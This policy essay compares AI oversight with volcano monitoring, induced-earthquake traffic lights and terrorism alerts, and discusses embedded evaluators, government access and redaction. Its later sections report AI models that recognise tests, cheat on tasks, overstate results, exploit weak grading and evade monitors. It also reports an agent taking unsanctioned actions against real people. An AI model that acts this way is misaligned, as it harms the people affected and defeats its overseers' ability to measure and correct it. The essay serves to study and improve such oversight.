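In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a limited task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

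Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused.

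Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public most needs a warning about these models, since the delay before open-weight models catch up gives no notice of the first system to have a dangerous ability. Transluce might see the first signs of danger in such a system and be able to tell only OpenAI.

The complete report does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the committee can halt a model's release, and that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had used its authority to delay releases. The committee is OpenAI's closest equivalent to an official who receives the scientists' evidence and makes the decision. But it belongs to the organisation it oversees,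 and the public learns of its decisions mostly by accident, as with Kolter's testimony.

Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

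Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, along with two safeguards. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Some requirement for confirmation is reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. But the company accused of a failing shouldn't be the only one able to confirm it. A neutral person with access to the records could do that instead.

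Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks all four choices are good but that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a host that might buy it. The law has kept USGS geologists out of that position since 1879.

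### Three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it named the assessors, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

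Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, employees who think they might be fired for a conversation will say less, and evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. The terms announced in November could help a little, because staff now know which conversations the company permits.

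OpenAI might reasonably want to speak with a single voice, as volcanologists do. But volcanologists' 1999 code also asks scientists to put public safety first and to share all their data with the team. A company that adopted only the single-voice rule would have a communications policy without those duties. California's law on frontier AI protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or inside the company, but it may not protect them if they talk to a private evaluator.

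### What governments can demand

The UK's AI Security Institute has skilled staff and its own tests, but it relies on companies to provide their models. In December 2026 a minister told the House of Commons that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment and has strong relationships with their developers (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Three months earlier, Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Relationships can therefore produce good access most of the time, but a company can still withhold a particular model. A volcano observatory would have the same problem if someone else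 could switch off its seismometers during an eruption.

In September, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face breach. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep both positions. ARIA doesn't test models for the government, so this is less serious than an evaluator holding shares. But AI expertise is scarce and companies pay well for it, so any public monitor will need strict rules about who may also work for an AI company.

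The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not regulate. The center tests models by agreement with their developers. Companies may share more with an agency that cannot punish them, but they are also free to share nothing. The leading developers have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge lets them decide how much access is enough.

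The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). In early December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped test environments. These investigations may show how far the powers reach. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission's powers begin only after the period in which the Hugging Face breach happened.

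American states have mostly required companies to disclose information. California and New York make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents by a deadline. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reports. Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit in 2028 will reveal little about the models of 2026, and its value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

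### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Nobody in these arrangements has the job of passing a finding to the people who need to prepare. Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, proposed an office to do this, in a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists. They divide the work among three groups:

- Finders, such as company staff and independent testers, discover that a model has a dangerous ability.
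- A coordinating office receives the report, checks how urgent it is and decides who should see it.
- Defenders, such as government agencies and AI companies, restrict the model, fix the weaknesses it could exploit or use the ability for defence.

The office would be part of the Commerce Department, with 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That budget is about a third of what the US volcano observatories typically cost. Separate working groups would prepare for different dangers. The Energy Department, for example, would lead on AI and nuclear weapons.

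On August 7, OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it released the model on September 3. This would have been a good test for an office with a list of contacts, which would have had 27 days to tell hospitals and software companies what to fix first. The office would also have had permanent staff to follow up, unlike the weekly council of officials and AI companies that Jen Easterly proposed.

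The plan depended on companies being required to report. When Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote the memo, an executive order required developers to send the government certain test results. They warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and recommended that Congress put the requirement into law so that it would survive. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Without a legal requirement, the office could still sign voluntary agreements, but companies with more to hide would tell it less.

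A clearinghouse also has no instruments of its own, much like a volcano office that collects reports from landowners but can't visit the mountains. It would work much better alongside a testing body that could check a report or notice that one was missing.

| Body | Access to the hazard | Freedom to publish | Power to require action |
|---|---|---|---|
| USGS volcano observatories | Legal duty to monitor and warn; own instruments | Publish most data and all alert levels | None; local officials order evacuations |
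| METR at Anthropic | By agreement, close to an employee's | Own conclusions; Anthropic can redact evidence | None |
| Assessors at OpenAI | By agreement, for set tasks and periods | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | None; can appeal to a board committee |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Publishes some results | None |
| European Commission | Legal power to evaluate models | Must protect trade secrets | Fines and limits on sale |
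| Proposed clearinghouse | Company reports, if a law required them | Shares reports with selected defenders | None |

USGS is useful even though it cannot order an evacuation, so an AI monitor doesn't need to control the hazard either. It does need access that the developer cannot withdraw after an unwelcome finding. Only the European Commission has a legal right to such access, but it has no long record of testing frontier models. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have that experience but lack the legal right.

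### Who may check the evaluators

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In the published version, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that work done by AI caused most of the increase.

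Anthropic refused on December 4. Pip White, who runs the company's UK and Irish business, explained that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), under the same title, asked for a copy in confidence by December 11, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

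Byrne has the better argument on this point. Anthropic is worried about rivals, and they would learn very little if a few legislators and their advisers read the evidence in confidence, unless someone leaked it. But legislators probably can't judge whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, so other specialists have to see it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who has written for METR, argues for wider publication. Auditors can check a company's accounts in private because accountants agree on how to keep them. But Cotra points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the tests they report. If experts judge such evidence in private, others cannot correct the experts' methods, and the field will be slow to develop standards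 that an auditor could apply.

Volcanologists made progress in the way Cotra recommends. They could work out how often unrest leads to an eruption only because observatories had shared their reports, including reports of unrest that was not followed by an eruption.

Redactions that expire would be a reasonable compromise. A company could withhold evidence that might help a competitor, give an unredacted copy to a government testing body immediately, and publish the withheld evidence after a year unless that body agreed that it was still dangerous. Open-weight models trail closed ones by well under a year, so many commercial secrets should be worth much less by then. Details that would help someone build a weapon could stay secret for longer. The company would have to agree to the publication date before the evaluators began work, when neither side knew what they would find.

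## Hazards that people cause and hazards that respond to being watched

Premise 6 of the argument for an AI observatory is that watching a hazard does not change it. This is true of volcanoes but doubtful for AI, because companies build the systems and can alter them after every test, and some models now show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. Geologists do study earthquakes caused by pumping fluid underground, a hazard that people create and can reduce. Terrorism and epidemics are better guides to hazards that react to warnings.

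### The traffic-light rule

Geothermal companies pump water into hot rock at high pressure to open cracks, so that water can circulate and carry heat to the surface. Gas companies use a similar method, called hydraulic fracturing or fracking, to release gas from shale. The water also raises the pressure inside nearby faults. This reduces the friction between their two sides, so a fault that was already close to slipping may slip.

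Operators try to limit these earthquakes with a traffic light. Seismometers around the well measure each small earthquake almost at once, and its magnitude determines what the operator does next:

- Green: carry on.
- Yellow: reduce the pressure or the flow.
- Red: stop.

Regulators set very different red-light thresholds. Bommer (2022), in *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*, lists magnitude 4.0 for Alberta and Illinois and 2.5 for California. A magnitude 4.0 earthquake releases about 180 times as much energy as a magnitude 2.5 earthquake.

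Pumping less reduces earthquakes in the long run. In 2016 Oklahoma ordered a 40% cut in the wastewater that oil companies injected in its most vulnerable areas, and earthquakes became less frequent, as researchers had predicted. But a traffic light has to work within hours or days, and Bommer points out that it assumes small earthquakes will come before any dangerous one and that pumping less will stop them from getting bigger.

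The first documented traffic light, at the Berlín geothermal field in El Salvador, never left green. Yet in September 2003 a magnitude 4.4 earthquake struck about 3 kilometres from the well, two weeks after a round of pumping had ended. This led Bommer, who helped design the system, to believe for a time that traffic lights did not work. As late as 2015, *A risk-mitigation approach to the management of induced seismicity* reported that no traffic light was known to have limited the impact of earthquakes in live use.

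Larger earthquakes can occur after pumping stops because the pressure already in the rock keeps spreading outwards and may reach a fault days or weeks later. *Discriminating between natural and anthropogenic earthquakes* explains that reducing the flow at the well has less and less effect as this pressure front moves away. Seismologists call the late earthquakes "trailing events".

Bommer now thinks engineers should allow for trailing events when they set the threshold. Working with James Verdon, he collected records from 35 fracking operations that had traffic lights. In three-quarters of them, no earthquake after pumping stopped was larger than the largest one during pumping. In another 17% the increase was one unit of magnitude or less, and the biggest increase was 1.6 units. An engineer can therefore work backwards:

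red light = magnitude to avoid − largest likely increase after stopping

With an allowance of 1.6, the red light should be set at magnitude 2.4 to avoid an earthquake of magnitude 4.0. Google's safety buffer involves the same kind of subtraction, except that Verdon and Bommer had 35 cases from which to estimate the gap. People are more likely to write up surprising earthquakes, so those cases aren't a random sample.

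### Basel, 2006

The Swiss city of Basel hoped to generate electricity for 10,000 homes from hot rock 4 to 5 kilometres underground. To be profitable, the $60 million project also had to sell heat to nearby homes, so the company drilled in a densely populated area. It began pumping at 6 p.m. on December 2, 2006, and stopped at 11:33 a.m. on December 8, according to *Static behaviour of induced seismicity* (2015).

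The company followed its traffic light. On the last morning, when small earthquakes turned the light yellow, it reduced the flow. After a magnitude 2.6 earthquake, it stopped pumping and began letting water out. Earthquakes of magnitude 2.7 and 3.4 came later. The larger one released about 16 times as much energy as the magnitude 2.6 earthquake, and people felt it across the city.

*Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016) faults thresholds chosen mainly by expert judgement. The early earthquakes already suggested that people would soon feel one, but the traffic light system was based only on what had already happened. The paper proposes an adaptive traffic light system that uses the latest pumping and earthquake data to forecast what will happen next. *Induced seismicity closed-form traffic light system for actuarial decision-making* (Mignan, Broccardo and colleagues, 2017)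 ties the forecast to a stated safety target. The public can then debate how much risk is acceptable, and engineers can calculate the corresponding magnitude.

Insurers paid out more than $9 million, although the confirmed damage was no worse than hairline cracks. The city commissioned a risk study and used its results to close the project. The study assumed that the earthquake had caused all the damage people claimed for. Prosecutors then tried the project manager, Markus Häring, for intentionally causing an underground landslide and an underground flood, but the court acquitted him.

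The insurance bill is weak evidence of how much harm the Basel earthquake did. In 2013 another Swiss geothermal project, at St Gallen, caused an earthquake of magnitude 3.5 with similar recorded shaking, and nobody claimed for damage. The ground in Basel may have amplified the shaking more, but people's expectations also differed. Residents of St Gallen had approved their project in a referendum. In Basel, a radio station spent a week asking listeners to report damage, and the project's owners advised insurers not to inspect the damage.

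### Pohang, 2017

The worst failure was at a geothermal project in South Korea, about 15 kilometres from Pohang, a city of about 500,000 people. Engineers there carried out five phases of pumping between January 2016 and September 2017. On November 15, 2017, about two months after the last phase, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck 510 metres from the site. It was the most destructive earthquake in South Korea since instrumental records began, according to *Earthquakes and very deep groundwater perturbation mutually induced*, and it remains the largest that any project of this kind has caused.

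The largest earlier earthquake at the site had a magnitude of 3.2, so the increase was 2.3 units, compared with a maximum of 1.6 after fracking. To keep the site below magnitude 4.5, the red light would have needed to be set at about 2.2. Nobody could have known that from the fracking records, and geothermal pumping may be more prone to large jumps.

Magnitude was also the wrong thing to focus on. *Operational and geological controls of coupled poroelastic stressing and pore-pressure accumulation* explains that the pumping had reactivated a fault that nobody had found before the project began. The small earthquakes traced the fault's shape. A geologist who mapped them could have seen that water was reaching a large fault, even if none was big enough to turn the light red.

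Wu, Vilarrasa and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic poromechanical analysis forecasts a notable exceedance probability*, estimated how likely such a large earthquake had been. They simulated the pumping many times with different plausible values for the stress and friction on the fault, and found a 7% to 15% chance of an earthquake at least that large. That range includes the 10% at which an evacuation around Vesuvius would be worthwhile, and stopping a pilot project costs far less than moving a city. But Wu and colleagues did the calculation years after the earthquake, when they already knew where the fault was.

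### Preston New Road, 2018–2019

Britain tried a much stricter rule. In 2011 the gas company Cuadrilla caused a magnitude 2.3 earthquake while fracking in Lancashire. The company's consultants recommended a red light at 1.7. Government reviewers pointed out that this limit would not have triggered any action before the 2.3 earthquake. They proposed 0.5, which is too small for people to feel, and ministers accepted it.

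Cuadrilla resumed fracking nearby, at Preston New Road, in October 2018. By January seismometers had detected more than 60 tiny earthquakes, and a few local people reported feeling two of them, according to *Effect of linguistic framing and information provision on attitudes towards induced seismicity*. Several turned the light red, and each time the company had to stop for at least 18 hours. In August 2019, a magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck about 60 hours after the latest round of pumping in a second well. More than 2,000 people sent reports to the British Geological Survey. The government halted fracking and made the ban indefinite later that year, shortly before a general election.

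Bommer thinks the threshold was far too low. He argues that it made the work impractical and frightened the public with news of earthquakes too small to notice, and he suggests a red light at magnitude 2.5. He advised the regulator on how much shaking was tolerable and earlier sat on the Basel project's scientific board, so he knows the subject well but isn't a neutral observer. *Inadequate Regulation of the Geological Aspects of Shale Exploitation in the UK* instead criticises the regulators as too lax. One of its complaints is that the Environment Agency let Cuadrilla replace a planned array of 80 buried seismometers with instruments in one nearby borehole.

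Neither threshold would have prevented the largest earthquake. The red light at 0.5 went on repeatedly, and Cuadrilla still caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake, which released about 4,000 times as much energy as one at the threshold. With a red light at 2.5, the company would probably have had no reason to stop until that earthquake happened. The argument about the threshold drew attention away from the condition for restarting. A pause of 18 hours does little to change the rock, so a better rule would have required the operator to show that something had changed before it pumped again.

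### A developer's duty to stop

At Preston New Road, the company had to stop when earthquakes reached a magnitude it had not chosen, and outside seismologists could measure the same earthquakes. Most AI developers choose their own thresholds, run the tests and decide what to do about the results. Gas companies aren't naturally more candid than AI companies. When earthquakes began at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands in 1991, the company that ran it at first denied that they were connected to its drilling. But it couldn't hide the earthquakes, and by 1993 it had accepted that gas production was the likely cause.

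In September 2026 OpenAI said that the industry had not solved its safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). The admission was unusually frank for a leading developer, but it left OpenAI free to decide when "much longer" would be over. A well operator who gave the same warning about underground pressure would still have to stop at the threshold set by the regulator.

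The UK's AI Security Institute came closer to a proper red light, although it was the tester, not the developer. In August 2026 it paused its riskiest tests after an AI agent had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the institute's three conditions for restarting: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs them. The institute resumed most testing about two months later, once it had met these conditions. The Lancashire rule would have been more useful with similar conditions for restarting.

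AI also has trailing events. When a company stops training a model, customers keep the copies they have downloaded, and rivals can go on using any methods the company has published. A red light for AI therefore has to be set below the level that people want to avoid, but nobody has a set of 35 cases from which to work out how far below.

### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

Terrorists look for weak targets, unlike water pressure, which acts on faults without choosing among them. For nine years, the United States tried to warn the public about terrorists with an alert scale much like those used for volcanoes.

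The government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. OODA Loop lists its five levels: green for a low risk of attack, blue for general, yellow for significant, orange for high and red for severe. Officials set the colour from classified intelligence and did not publish criteria for changing it.

Travellers who saw an orange alert at an airport could not tell which city was in danger, what kind of attack officials expected or what to do about it. They also could not judge whether the alert level was right. Unlike publishing a seismogram, publishing the evidence for a terrorism alert might expose an informant. Critics accused the government of using the colours as a political tool, according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009). Fair or not, officials could not rebut the charge without revealing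 their evidence.

In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, ordered a review of the department's colour-coded terrorism alerts. Her task force disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but it found that the code suffered from "a lack of credibility and clarity" (Thomas and Ryan, 2011, *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*). It still thought the country needed a dedicated warning system for terrorism, according to the minutes of its presentation to the department's advisory council (HSAC, 2009). Its other recommendations, reproduced by Security Debrief, show how little the colour system had to support it. They included written criteria for changing the level, a procedure for applying those criteria to new information, and staff to manage the system in a crisis.

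The government dropped the colours in April 2011. The replacement has two levels, elevated and imminent, and officials issue an alert only for a particular threat and a limited time. In its announcement, reproduced in the City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System*, the department promised to give people whatever information it could to help them stay safe. Alerts that expire are an improvement because officials must decide again whether the danger continues, whereas they could leave the old system at yellow indefinitely without making a decision.

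Attackers also hear the warning, a problem that better wording could not solve. For example, an attack on an airport might have a 50% chance of succeeding and an attack on a railway station 40%. An alert puts more guards in the airport and cuts the chance of success there to 10%. If the attackers, like lava, could not react to the alert, their chance of success would fall by 40 percentage points. But they can attack the station instead, so it falls by only 10.

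Terrorists can also wait. If nothing happens during an orange terrorism alert, the intelligence may have been wrong, guards may have deterred the attackers, or the attack may still come. Officials therefore can't count hits and false alarms as Japan's volcanologists do. Criminals who use AI can also adapt, since they can read a company's announcement about which abilities it has restricted.

### Lessons for epidemics

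Warnings about a virus can change the behavior of the people who spread it. If an alert persuades them to stay at home, fewer fall ill, and the forecast that prompted the alert then looks exaggerated. Carina Fearnley applied her work on volcano alert levels to COVID-19 in *Lessons from volcano warnings in predicting the next pandemic*.

Fearnley's first lesson is that alert levels can raise awareness and prompt action, provided that scientists and decision-makers explain what they know to each other. She also warns of a gap between knowing about a hazard and knowing the risk it poses, which makes it hard to decide when to raise or lower a level. Political considerations also affect the choice of level, as they do at the US volcano observatories, and a country coming out of lockdown could hardly avoid them.

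Fearnley's more original point is that most pandemic warnings come once a disease is spreading, whereas volcanologists watch for the conditions that precede an eruption. She wants health agencies to pay similar attention to deforestation and intensive livestock farming, which make new diseases more likely. Many countries invented alert levels during the pandemic, but she found no study comparing them, so it isn't clear which worked best.

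### Models that suspect a test

AI differs from viruses and terrorists because the system being tested may itself notice the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Signs of it may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute warned, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of the runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

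A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its written principles for Claude. If Mythos 5.2 behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, the 96% figure would matter little.

The evidence on whether AI models behave differently when watched is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests probably made these models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A false description of the purpose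 shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

A smaller experiment found the reverse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it was tempting to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and the contrast with the earlier model suggests that a finding about one generation may not hold for the next.

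Anthropic has looked inside Mythos 5.2 for the same thing. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, its tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse. The complaint is fair, because a volcanologist who knew that a tiltmeter was off, but not in which direction, would not know how to use its readings.

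A model can also be more dangerous when it believes that a situation is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the incident that led the AI Security Institute to pause its tests. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated.

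### What a good result is worth

Evaluation awareness does most damage to good results. Say that evaluators begin by thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model passes their test 95% of the time. An unsafe model passes 20% of the time if it behaves as it would in real use, and 90% if it recognises the test and behaves better. Bayes' rule then gives:

| | Unsafe model behaves as usual | Unsafe model behaves better when tested |
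|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model that passes is safe | 83% | 51% |
| Chance that a model that fails is unsafe | 94% | 67% |

In the right-hand column, a pass moves the evaluators' estimate only from 50% to 51%, so they learn almost nothing from it. A failure is still informative, so *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation.

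This question now matters in practice because newer models are getting good results. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. After the incident with Mythos 5, newer models also behaved better than it had. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether this improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. Both explanations predict the same good score, so more scores of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement.

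### Training towards the score

A developer whose release date or reputation depends on a safety score will try to improve it. This isn't dishonest, since tests are meant to find faults so that developers can fix them. But training can improve the score either by removing the bad behaviour or by teaching the model to avoid it only in situations that resemble the test, and the developer sees the same improvement either way. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

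peralice's results look like a mild case. On a benchmark of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In most of the benchmark's environments it hardly cheated at all. But it seemed to overstate its results and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 did. If that holds up, the improvement was real but narrower than the benchmark suggested.

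Scores can mislead even when nobody trains on them. If ten versions of a model all misbehave in 10% of situations and each is tested in 100 situations, the best of the ten will typically misbehave only five or six times, by luck. A company that releases that version and publishes its score will report about half the true rate of misbehavior.

Imperfect detection makes this worse. The AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating in capability tests as lower bounds, because its monitoring may miss some attempts. If a developer trains a model to avoid the cheating that a monitor catches, the remaining attempts will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

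People can sometimes keep a hazard they cause under control by adjusting what they do in response to a warning signal. In *Loading of a porous rock with constant micro-seismic event rate suppresses seismicity*, Mangriotis, Cartwright-Taylor and colleagues (2025) squeezed small cylinders of sandstone until they broke. Under steady squeezing, the final failure took about a minute. In another test, the apparatus eased off whenever the rock produced more than about one cracking sound a second. The final failure then took about 50 minutes, with fewer and weaker cracking sounds. Coal miners had already used a similar method, releasing stress whenever a certain type of tremor became too frequent, and worked in that mine for more than four years without a major outburst.

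The method works because the rate of cracking sounds rises and falls with the speed at which the cracks grow, so an engineer who keeps the rate low also slows the cracks. Nobody has shown such a close link between an AI model's score on a safety test and its behaviour in use, and training on the test can weaken whatever link there is. The obvious precaution is to keep back some tests that developers never train on or use to choose between versions. It would be better if someone other than the developer held these tests.

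### What an artificial system allows

Despite these difficulties, AI is in some ways much easier to study than a volcano. People can copy an AI system, run it again under slightly different conditions, look inside it and switch it off.

Seismologists still disagree about exactly how pumping water underground set off the Pohang earthquake, and Wu and colleagues had to simulate the fault because nobody could repeat the event. After the incident with Mythos 5, by contrast, Järviniemi and colleagues put the same model into replicas of the original test and varied them. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so its belief that the targets were simulated does not fully explain its behaviour. They also found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

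Repetition also makes estimates more precise. Nine bad runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate in that test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. If 430 runs gave the same share, the range would narrow to about 17% to 25%. But repetition can't correct a bias. If a model behaves differently in the replica than in real use, even ten thousand runs will only give a precise estimate of how it behaves in the replica.

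Looking inside the model might correct some of that bias. Volcanologists have to infer what magma is doing from the surface, while Anthropic's researchers can examine a model's activity as it makes a choice. At present, they can more easily tell that awareness of a test played a part than what the model would have done without that awareness. This advantage may also shrink because AI systems, unlike volcanoes, can become harder to monitor from one year to the next. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

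Switching a system off is the most valuable of these advantages because it doesn't require knowing why the system misbehaved. It works only if the developer notices the misbehavior in time and still controls every copy.

### Which difference matters more

For common kinds of misbehaviour, the advantages of monitoring an artificial system probably outweigh the problem that it responds to being watched. Models cheat on tasks or ignore restrictions often enough in real use for a company to count the cases, so OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. If a model ignores restrictions in 2% of tests and 4% of comparable real tasks, evaluators know that the tests underestimate the problem by half, and they can correct for the error or build a better test. An organisation monitoring AI with access to both sets of records would know more about ordinary failures than most observatories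 know about their volcanoes.

For a rare and catastrophic act, such as a model deliberately helping to cause a disaster when it sees a real opportunity, the possibility that the model responds to being watched matters more than the ease of copying it. There is no record of real cases to compare with the tests, so nobody can measure how far the tests mislead. Even a perfect score across thousands of reruns would not settle whether the model behaves well only when tested, so developers should rely more on limits that work even if it does. They can restrict what the model can access, require approval for irreversible actions, and make sure they can shut it down.

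Evaluation awareness could deter bad behaviour, much as speed cameras that may be empty still slow drivers down, but only if a model cannot tell tests from real work and behaves better when it suspects a test. Developers would have to keep checking the first condition with the same kind of test. The second does not always hold, since Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had decided they were not real.
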